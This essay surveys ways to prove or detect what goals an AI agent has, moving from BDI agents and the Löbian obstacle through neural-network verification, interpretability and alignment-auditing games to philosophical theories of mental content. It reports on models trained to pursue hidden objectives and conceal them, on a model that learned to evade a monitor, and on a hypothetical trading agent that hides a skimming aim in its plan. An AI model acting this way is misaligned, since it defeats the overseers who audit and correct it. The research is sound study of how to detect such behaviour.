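None of these theorems is about where the satellite actually is. Fisher and colleagues leave this out deliberately, because no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. They also want to judge the agent somewhat as we judge people. If someone takes account of all the information they have and competently makes the safest choice they can see, we consider that safe behavior, even if it turns out badly. Safety cases for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the plane safe, but if a BDI agent replaces the pilot, one can check that assumption.

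A proof about an agent's choices can still become part of a proof about outcomes if someone adds assumptions about the world. Dennis and colleagues' search robot looks for a person buried in rubble on a three-by-three grid. A model checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. An automatic theorem prover then derived that the robot will actually find the person, but this required assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because they might keep moving to squares the robot has already left.

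The cruise-control agent shows how this could work on a larger scale. Other researchers had already proven that cars will not collide if they accelerate only when the gap is safe according to a formula. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. If the software that supplies this belief calculates the formula correctly, the two proofs together show that cars controlled by the agent will not collide.

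The earlier mouse with the reversed map would pass any check of its choices, because it always makes the move it believes will reach the cheese. Fisher and colleagues would call it innocent, but it would still fail to bring cheese to a partner who is waiting for it.

A trading program can satisfy the theorem "it never intends a deal that it believes harms its partner" by never forming the belief that a deal harms its partner. Ruling this out requires a second theorem about how the program forms its beliefs, for instance that whenever the accounts show a loss for the partner, the program comes to believe that there is one. AJPF's language can express this because it has an operator for what is true in the simulated environment. Fisher and colleagues treat the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a question that needs its own analysis.

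They would like to extend the method to probabilities. One property they suggest is that the agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely than its other options to lead to a bad situation. This would need refining, since a mouse that obeyed it would probably never leave its nest. They also mention that bad situations differ in seriousness, and a workable version would presumably have to weigh risks against benefits. It would then begin to resemble a utility function, and the partner would have to agree with the weights.

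### Agents that act only on proof

In the BDI programs above, a person decided in advance which actions serve which goal. Another kind of agent works this out itself by searching for proofs. Let G be a formal sentence that states the goal, such as "the mouse gets the cheese", and let T be a system of axioms. The agent takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that if it does b, then G. Because G is part of the test for every action, anyone who reads the program can see what the agent is aiming for.

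In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what happens when such an agent can build a successor. They wanted designs that "tile", meaning that each agent approves building another with the same goal and the same standard of proof, and so on indefinitely, but such designs are surprisingly difficult to create.

Suppose the parent and the successor both use T and G. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will do b only if T proves that doing b leads to G. To conclude that whatever the successor does will lead to G, the parent also needs the principle that whatever T proves is true.

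A theorem by Martin Löb shows that T can't supply this principle in general. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves that conditional, and add "not S" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove S. This is equivalent to proving that T with "not S" added is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means T proves S.

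If T proved the principle for every statement, T would prove it for "0 = 1" and therefore prove that 0 = 1. The parent can use the principle only for statements that it could have proven anyway. So before approving the successor, the parent has to work through the successor's possible actions itself. This problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, defeats the purpose of building a successor that is better at finding proofs.

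The parent can easily prove that the successor's goal is G, because it can read G in the successor's code and prove that G governs every action. But it can't prove that an agent with this goal, reasoning just as the parent does, will achieve G.

The obstacle can also be avoided in some cases. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting another agent's judgment about one particular action from affirming in advance that all its judgments will be correct, which is harder. Löb's theorem affects both. Even for one action, the parent can't go from "T proves that this leads to G" to "this leads to G" unless it can prove the second statement anyway. But if the successor sends its proof along with the action, the parent can check the proof and so establish the result in T itself. This is proof-carrying code again, and it works as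 long as the parent is around to check. A human engineer can avoid the obstacle by assuming, as an additional axiom, that T proves only truths.

An agent could use the same trick. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but that successor can approve only one that uses T₈. An agent that uses T itself can't approve any successor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. They still considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

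Later work relaxes different parts of the problem. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) starts from a proof that certain agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic properties, and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are such environments. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the logic that expresses the agent's beliefs to avoid the obstacle. The drawback is that "the agent believes S" can no longer simply mean "the agent's axioms prove S", since Löb's theorem holds for proof in any ordinary system that includes arithmetic.

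Another option is to limit what can change. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions restricting which parts of its own source code a machine may rewrite. For learning systems, a comment on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* similarly suggests assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while what it learns becomes very capable. The commenter thinks this might make it easier to prove that an AI will end up with desirable properties, and that only people who want an AI to improve itself without limit would then face the full obstacle.

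Another option is to drop the requirement that an agent act only on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Their agents are "updateless", which roughly means that they choose a whole policy from the standpoint they had before seeing any evidence. According to one of the theorems, as restated in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself to the best action that doesn't. The theorem assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real program does. It also allows the agent to be indifferent between the two actions, so a partner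 who wanted the agent to keep its goal would need a stronger result. More recently, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski has been studying when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to the whole approach. To prove anything about its environment, an agent must assume some prior probabilities, such as how reliable its memory is. These are arbitrary, so a proof that an action will lead to cheese is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This is a good objection to proofs about outcomes, and Fisher and colleagues avoid them for much the same reason. It is weaker against a proof about what an agent's code will select given certain inputs, which assumes only that the computer works as specified.

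### When the label is accurate

A proof about a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent shows that an entry in a data structure called "goals" affects the agent's choice of actions in a specific way. Whether that entry is a goal in the ordinary sense depends on the rest of the program.

Suppose a programmer swaps the two instructions in the mouse's plans, so that it moves right when it believes the cheese is on the left. The goal set still contains have_cheese, and the mouse still selects a plan for it, so by the formal definitions it intends to have cheese. But it walks away from the cheese every time, and it has no false belief about its movements that would explain this. The checker counts a plan as a plan for getting cheese because the programmer listed it under that goal, regardless of what the instructions do.

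The original mouse is similar to the lookup table. It has two plans, one for each position of the cheese, and the goal works as a switch that turns them on. Removing the goal would stop the mouse, so the goal affects its behavior, unlike an unused variable with the same name. But removing the power switch would also stop the mouse, so this test doesn't distinguish a goal from a power switch.

A better mouse would have a single plan for getting anywhere:

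```
+!at(P) : {B next_step(P, D)} <- move(D)
```

The mouse's beliefs now include a map that gives the direction D of the next step toward each place P. If the goal is at(cheese), the mouse goes to the cheese, and replacing the goal with at(nest) sends it to the nest with no other change to the program. If a wall moves and the mouse updates its map, it takes a new route to the same place. A model checker can verify all of this in a small maze. This mouse seems to have the goal of reaching the cheese, including on the structural reading. The proofs don't explain what makes the word "cheese" in its code refer to cheese, because they would still hold if the programmer had written "x17" instead.

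The partner also has to know which kind of goal is on the list. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, built their system so that each agent language can supply its own definition. The mouse above has an "achieve" goal, which it keeps until it believes it has succeeded. Had it been a "perform" goal, the mouse would carry out its plan once and then drop the goal, whether or not it got any cheese. "G have_cheese" can be true of both mice, although only one of them will persist. (A similar dispute about what an agent's words commit it to arose over languages for communication between agents.)

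A plan can also contain an aim that isn't listed as a goal, which is a more serious problem for trust. Suppose a trading program's only listed goal is fair_trade, and its plan for that goal is to find a deal, move 1% of the money to its owner's account, and sign. The checker will correctly confirm that fair_trade is the program's only goal and that the program always intends to trade fairly. Earlier, it was unclear whether a mouse that always goes left had a goal or a bias. In a BDI language, the answer depends on where the programmer put the code, so a dishonest programmer can hide an aim by writing it into a plan.

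The partner can guard against this by also asking for a proof that the program never transfers money to anyone outside the deal. That proof is about behavior, and it may provide most of the protection the partner needs. The proof about the goal adds the assurance that the program will keep looking for a fair deal if its first attempt falls through.

Agents that act only on proof leave less room for this trick, because every action has to pass a test that contains the goal sentence, and nobody can simply list an action under the goal. But such an agent may still do anything that provably leads to G, including taking the 1% along the way, unless G itself rules that out.

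### Programs with learned parts

Fisher and colleagues designed their method for layered systems. The BDI agent at the top makes the important decisions, and the layer below handles continuous control, sometimes with neural networks. The proofs cover only the top layer. This is reasonable for a satellite whose important choices are few and discrete, such as whether to switch fuel lines.

A language model could serve as a sensor in this arrangement. It might read messages from a trading partner and report one of a fixed list of beliefs, such as "offer accepted" or "offer refused". Because the model checker tries every combination of reports, a theorem about the BDI agent's choices would hold even if the language model misread the messages. The main difficulty is the number of combinations, since twenty yes-or-no reports give more than a million at each step. Dennis and colleagues had to restrict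 the inputs even for a satellite with three thrusters. If a language model could add any English sentence to the agent's beliefs, exhaustive checking would be infeasible unless the plans ignored nearly all of those sentences.

If the language model also writes the plans, the earlier proof no longer applies, because it was about a program with different plans. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't considered planning and learning in any detail. They would like an agent to check that each new plan wouldn't violate any important property when carried out. This should be feasible for simple properties. A small program can reject any plan that contains a forbidden instruction, and someone can prove that it always does, as with the output filter described earlier. It is harder to show that a new plan serves the goal it is listed under, because this requires a model of what the actions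 do.

In the simulated town, the agents' goals are sentences in a file, and a language model generates the agents' actions in response to them. One could prove that the sentence about the Valentine's Day party stays in the file and that the program includes it in every request to the model. But the program has no rule connecting that sentence to the party planner's invitations, whereas Gwendolen's rules determine how an entry in the goal set affects the agent's next step. In the town, the sentence's effect depends on the weights of a neural network.

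## Goals in the weights of trained networks

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They specify the network's computation exactly, and anyone who has them can run, copy or modify the network. But the weights aren't labeled with their roles. A partner could look up a Gwendolen agent's goal list, or find the line of the planner mouse's code that scores outcomes. Nobody wrote a goal list or a scoring line into a trained network, and training may not have produced anything that corresponds to either.

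### Proving something about a whole region of inputs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the standard verification problem for networks as showing that no input in a given region leads to an unsafe output. The region may contain infinitely many inputs.

Suppose a neural network controls a mouse. Its input, x, is how far to the right the cheese is, and the mouse moves right if the output is above zero. The network has two neurons, which compute ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. We want to prove that the mouse moves right whenever x is between 0 and 1.

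A fast method tracks the range of each neuron. The first is between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output is somewhere between 0 and 2. This doesn't rule out zero, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". The output is actually always 1, but the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x. Splitting the region in half fixes this. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron is between 1 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof.

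There are also exact methods. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and once we fix which ReLUs do which, the network is a linear function that is easy to analyze. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations. Good solvers can usually skip most of them.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Here, a counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. Nobody knows of a similarly quick way to check that a property holds for every input, so an honest agent may have no short proof to send its partner.

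Transformers, the networks behind language models, are even harder to prove things about because they can read long texts. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position attends to exactly one other, and proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case time therefore grows doubly exponentially with the transformer's size. Whether an agent ever moves away from the cheese is a question of this kind. So is whether two transformers always give the same output, which a partner might want to know after an agent replaces its network.

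The difficulty is that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can check that its input counts correctly from 0 to 2^(2^N). If N is 6, the count reaches about 1.8 × 10^19, and the shortest text that makes the agent misbehave could be at least that long. Limiting the input to a million tokens rules out such extreme cases, but the number of shorter texts is still far too large to search.

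Decidability also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that a similar question is undecidable for the idealized transformers that theorists usually study. The question becomes decidable with the fixed-width arithmetic that real computers use, but answering it can still take exponential time or worse.

Großmann points out that these are worst-case results, which don't imply that every network or every property is hard to verify.

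### Agarwal's argument against certificates

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable verifier runs in time polynomial in the system's size. Agarwal also shows how to get any two of these properties by giving up the third.

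Part of the argument relies on the complexity results above. The rest resembles Gumbau Mezquita's point that testing can cover only part of a system's behavior. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that never tries an input in that range can't tell them apart.

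However, Agarwal defines a verifier as receiving the system itself, and θ is this system's only parameter, so a verifier can read θ, compare it with 0.05, and always be right. For someone who has the weights, the only obstacle is the complexity results, which rule out a perfect verifier for all networks if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Agarwal also acknowledges that the undecidability result doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, which have limited context and finite precision.

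Agarwal tested the range-tracking method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The method certified this for a smaller square with 49% of the area, but failed for 64% and above. Agarwal takes this to confirm that a sound and tractable verifier must be incomplete, but an exact check of this network would be tractable. Each of the 32 neurons switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. Since the network is linear in each piece, an exact check needs at most 529 small calculations. It would either prove the property for the whole square or find a point where it fails. A failure is quite possible, since the network has 95% accuracy.

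All of these results concern the network's outputs, but on the structural reading, a proof that the network has a goal would have to involve its internal mechanism.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of this kind to shorten proofs about how well a model performs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

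The simplest proof runs a model on all 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across models, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues looked inside the models and found that they pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. A prover who knows this can check only sequences with at most three different numbers and show that the model does no worse on the rest. That proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly 4 million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A shorter proof, with 2^21 operations, guarantees only 70.2%.

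The guarantees get weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. In practice these mostly cancel, but a prover who can't explain them has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to the approach, since the worst-case errors grow quickly from one component to the next.

These theorems are still about accuracy. A proof that a network picks the largest number doesn't show how it does so, because the longest proof gives the best guarantee without using any understanding of the network. But a short proof with a strong guarantee is good evidence that the explanation behind it is right. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this idea to 100 small networks trained on permutations of five objects. A proof based on the researchers' explanation guaranteed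 nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The researchers examined the networks with a 0% guarantee and found that many deviated from the explanation.

Later work has proved statements about parts of a network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces some behavior. Hadad and colleagues joined standard image-recognition networks with candidate circuits, combining each pair into one larger network with a shared input. They then used an ordinary verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a region. With circuits found by the usual sampling methods, even tiny changes to the input could make the circuit's output diverge from the network's.

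Such a proof shows that a circuit is sufficient, but other circuits might be too. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network of six components whose output always equals its second input. One component is enough to produce this output, and so is a pair of others, neither of which is enough alone. A trained mouse could similarly contain both a planner and a memorized table that always agree, and one could prove that either one alone reproduces every move. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that neither this approach nor Gross and colleagues' identifies a unique true circuit, and that both still work only on small models.

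Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a network at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, after rebuilding the network to make verification easier. The task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Somani removed the layers that normalize the network's internal values, replaced some attention heads with short readable programs, and retrained only the parts that use those programs' results. In 67 seconds, a solver proved that a circuit with three connections gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that each connection is necessary for some of them, and that small disturbances to the final internal state don't change the answer. The proof doesn't apply to the original network. For a very similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

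A network may not use a readable goal that someone installs in it. In an earlier step of this work, Somani put programs into a network with about 8,000 parameters and retrained it. The network performed well again, but it had learned to bypass the programs. An agent could likewise display a component that scores joint profit while other weights make its decisions. Somani then froze all the weights outside the programs, so that retraining couldn't create a bypass, and measured any bypass that already existed. A partner should ask for similar safeguards.

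Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied two attention heads in the first layer of the ordinary GPT-2. Earlier researchers had found that these heads detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that each head keeps attending to the same place when the numbers representing the input change slightly. For the smallest changes they tested, they succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. When the changes were four times as large, certification failed for both heads. Even those changes are, by their calibration, only about 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certificates don't cover any rewording of a sentence.

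Many interpretations of larger models also depend on a stand-in, a second network such as a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to re-express the model's internal state as a short list of active features, each with a readable label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. The most active features initially concern pathogens, but after a word is replaced with a synonym, they concern workplace culture.

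In one of Ladner and Althoff's tests on GPT-2, another language model rephrased a sentence, and at the worst layer only about 2 of the 20 most active features were still in the top 20. They also proved bounds on how far the stand-in can depart from the model. Retraining the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features after rewording. This may be partly due to the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time. They had to check each layer separately because current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

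### Looking for a goal in a model that navigates

For larger models, researchers have to rely on experiments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moves through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model reads the whole grid as text, along with instructions to reach a goal square, and chooses one step at a time.

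The model chose a best possible step 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps went toward the key. They suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If the model were scored on reaching the goal square, these steps would count as errors, although they could also be signs of another aim.

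The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict something about the situation from the model's internal activations. One probe predicted what was on each square. It was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The first probe was poor at finding walls, but its guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

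The researchers then checked whether the model's steps were optimal on the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5% were. Of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often goes wrong because its map is wrong. But the evidence is fairly weak, because even more of the model's steps, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid, and with only four possible moves, some of the matches will be coincidences.

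Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. Using activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning, the probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 25% and 0.1%. With activations recorded after the reasoning, accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, while accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%. So as the model reasons, its activations seem to shift from encoding the grid to encoding the next move.

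The probes therefore found rough plans and beliefs about the grid, but not a goal in the structural sense. One of the map's labels is "goal", but it only marks a location, like the planner mouse's record of where the cheese is.

It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probes decoded. The researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the kind of position the probes read, did not change its moves. Its moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid. No state the probes decoded has yet passed List's test for being a cause of the agent's actions.

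### Looking for an objective that researchers planted

The navigating model's goal was in its instructions. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a harder problem, an auditing game in which investigators had to find an objective that training had put into a model's weights. They meant the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Reward models are the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

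In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a new tool and an AI agent as the investigator. The tool consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a paragraph of English and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from that paragraph. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, so the paragraph has to contain information about the activation.

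According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators without access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the answer, and read in its output that the behavior matched a known bias of reward models.

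This is impressive because nobody specified what the tool should look for, and its training texts didn't include the invented documents. But success meant finding evidence that the model *knew* of its behaviors as documented reward-model biases, which is a belief. To infer a goal, the investigator has to add that the model behaves this way because it wants a high score. That is a very natural explanation, but the tool doesn't detect it directly.

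The paragraphs can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they sometimes mention phrases missing from the text the model was reading, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. In one such test, the tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit" while writing a couplet. The researchers changed the paragraph to be about a mouse, turned it back into an activation, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

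*Diff Mining* (2026) applied a different method to Marks and colleagues' model, which compares the scores that models give to possible next words. It found the words "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases. The biases it found depended on which texts the researchers used for the comparison. An investigator can use such a list of words to decide where to look, but someone still has to work out what the behaviors have in common.

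Conversing with a model can sometimes reveal more about what it has learned than examining its internals. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country. AI investigators did best with tools that only converse with the model, using varied prompts generated by another model. According to Anthropic's summary, interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models. Even when a tool produced accurate evidence, investigators often failed to benefit because they underused the tool or drew the wrong conclusion.

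### The missing answer key

All these audits use planted behaviors because the researchers need to know the right answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* explains that otherwise it is hard to tell whether an audit has missed something. Similarly, anyone who builds a goal detector has to test it on agents whose goals are already known.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have labeled examples of strategic deception, because labeling them requires claims about what a model believes and wants. In one example, a model summarizes loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. The model might be planning to fool the monitor, or it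 might have a reflex to write harshly about some people, and the summaries would look the same in either case.

Training a goal into a model doesn't entirely settle what its goal is, because researchers know what they rewarded but not what the model learned. Marks and colleagues' model could have learned a single objective, getting high scores, or 47 separate habits. The model also acted on biases that its training documents described but that it was never rewarded for acting on, which is good evidence against separate habits. But it might have learned to do whatever the documents describe, without having high scores as a goal. The researchers would count a detector that reported the goal of high scores as correct in either case.

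Written programs can supply some known cases for testing a detector. One could convert the planner mouse and the lookup-table mouse into networks with the same outputs and see whether the detector distinguishes them. This would be a useful minimum test, but a detector that passes it might still fail on networks whose structure comes from training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly validated a measure of whether Claude believed it was being tested. They couldn't observe the belief, so they changed things that ought to affect it, for example by making test prompts more realistic, and confirmed the measure moved in the expected direction. They conclude that the measure is suitable for comparisons but doesn't show how strongly the model holds the belief. One could test a goal detector the same way, given some change to a model that everyone agrees should strengthen or weaken its goal.

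### What a structural proof would need

Existing tools can express the theorem suggested earlier for the planner mouse, that reversing the signs of its scores reverses its moves. Suppose a trained mouse has a component that seems to score outcomes by whether they include cheese. One could join the network to a copy with that component's scores reversed, as Hadad and colleagues do with circuits. If the network is small enough, a verifier could then determine whether the copy's moves are the reverse of the original's throughout a region of inputs.

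That test isn't sufficient, because the last neuron before the output also passes it. If that neuron is positive when the mouse goes right and negative when it goes left, reversing its sign reverses every move, but it represents only the direction of the next move. A component that represents the outcome should give a high score to both routes in a maze where one route to the cheese starts left and the other starts right. When the cheese moves, the component should give a lower score to a route that no longer leads there. These conditions also concern inputs and activations, so one could add them to the theorem. The proof should also show that no other part of the network takes over when the component points elsewhere, since Somani's network learned to do that.

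Nobody has proved a theorem like this about a language model. The proofs described above cover toy tasks, small networks, single attention heads or a rebuilt network, while the tools that work on models like Claude produce paragraphs that may contain errors. The computation required is one obstacle, and the worst-case errors that Gross and colleagues describe are another. A given network may also have no such component. Its goal might be spread across many layers, as the failure of single-layer changes in the navigating model hints, or the network might work more like a very large lookup table. The structural claim would then be false, even if the network reliably reached the cheese.

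## What the goal refers to in the world

Suppose someone proves a structural theorem showing that a mouse predicts what v, a number in its memory, will be at the end of each path and takes the path with the highest prediction. The number goes up near cheese and also near the smell of cheese. The theorem is only about v, so it doesn't establish whether the mouse wants the cheese or the smell.

### One program and three goals

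The value of v comes from a smell sensor. In the training cage, cheese always smells, nothing else smells of cheese, and the sensor always works. "It wants cheese", "it wants to smell cheese" and "it wants a high number in v" therefore predict the same moves.

A cage with three arms separates them.

| What is in the arm | Cheese | Smell of cheese | Value of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese sealed in a glass jar | yes | no | 0 |
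| Cotton wool soaked in cheese scent | no | yes | 8 |
| A magnet that disturbs the sensor | no | no | 10 |

Once the mouse has explored the arms and learned the value of v in each, it goes to the magnet. One observer may conclude that it has always wanted a high number, another that it wants cheese and mistakes the magnet for an especially large piece, and a third that it wants the smell and has a faulty nose. The observers agree about every line of the code but disagree about which of the mouse's visits are mistakes.

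A more complicated program would narrow down what the goal refers to. Suppose the mouse also has eyes, keeps one variable for "cheese here" and another for the sensor reading, and knows that magnets disturb the sensor. If it scores "cheese here", it will walk past the magnet to the jar, and someone could prove that it isn't pursuing the sensor reading. But "cheese here" might track yellow patches rather than cheese, and a jar of yellow wax would raise the same question.

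### What makes a variable about cheese

Philosophers have long asked what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another. According to causal theories, a mental symbol means "dog" because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why this is too simple. A fox in bad light can also cause the symbol, so the theory has to explain why the symbol doesn't mean "dog or fox". Dogs cause the symbol by way of an image on the retina, so the theory also has to explain why the symbol doesn't mean the image. Both problems arise for the mouse, where the cotton wool corresponds to the fox and the scent in the air corresponds to the retinal image.

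Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that a representation refers only to what causes it under normal conditions. For example, the number of rings in a tree represents its age if the weather was normal. If the training cage defines normal conditions for the mouse, this rule excludes the cotton wool and the magnet, but not the smell, which is part of the causal chain on every normal occasion. According to the encyclopedia, there is no generally accepted way to pick out the right causes.

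On a causal theory, nobody can determine the mouse's goal from its code alone. A proof that v is about cheese would need premises about what raises v in the mouse's surroundings, which conditions are normal, and which link in the causal chain v is about. Experiments can support the first premise, but the other two depend on the theory.

Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down toward the oxygen-free mud they need. The magnets could represent the mud or only magnetic north. Fred Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby signals could be what it represents. A mouse that can learn to find cheese by color, texture and the sound of a wrapper would meet this condition. The condition could be partly checked in code, though philosophers still dispute whether it solves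 the problem.

On teleological theories, content depends on function, which usually means whatever evolution or learning selected something for. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Ruth Millikan's theory implies that the frog's visual signal means "frog food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when food was there. Karen Neander's theory implies that it means "something small, dark and moving", because frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to nutrition. For the mouse, v would probably be about food on Millikan's theory and about things that give off a certain smell on Neander's, so the cotton wool would fool the mouse only on Millikan's theory.

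David Papineau applies the idea directly to desires, and holds that a desire is for the effect it has the purpose of producing. Suppose one programmer trained a mouse by rewarding it for the weight of cheese it ate, and another by rewarding it for the recorded value of v. In the training cage, both methods reward the same moves, so they could produce identical programs. On a theory like Papineau's, one program would want cheese and the other might want a high value of v. A proof of either goal would need the training history as a premise. It would also need a rule for choosing among the effects that training favored, because the mouse's moves led to chewing as well as to cheese.

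Davidson's Swampman case makes this dependence on history look strange. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact replica of Davidson. On the standard teleological theories, the replica has no beliefs or desires, because nothing selected its parts for anything. A copy of the mouse's program that someone typed by accident would likewise have no goal, although it would make the same moves. Some philosophers avoid this result by defining functions without history. Bence Nanay, for example, defines them by what would help an organism survive and reproduce, so the premises are about its surroundings instead of its past.

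Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, who enjoy seeing red and so climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The habit spread only because it kept them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, that history makes the kimu's inner state about the absence of snorf. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk over to it. Someone who accepted the theory could prove from the kimu's history that they are seeking safety, but the proof would be a bad guide to where they will go.

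Externalism is the more general view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that people on Earth nevertheless meant H₂O by "water", while their duplicates on Twin Earth meant XYZ. Other philosophers extended the argument from words to beliefs. If it also applies to simple programs, two copies of the mouse could have different goals because one lives among cheese and the other among a perfect imitation.

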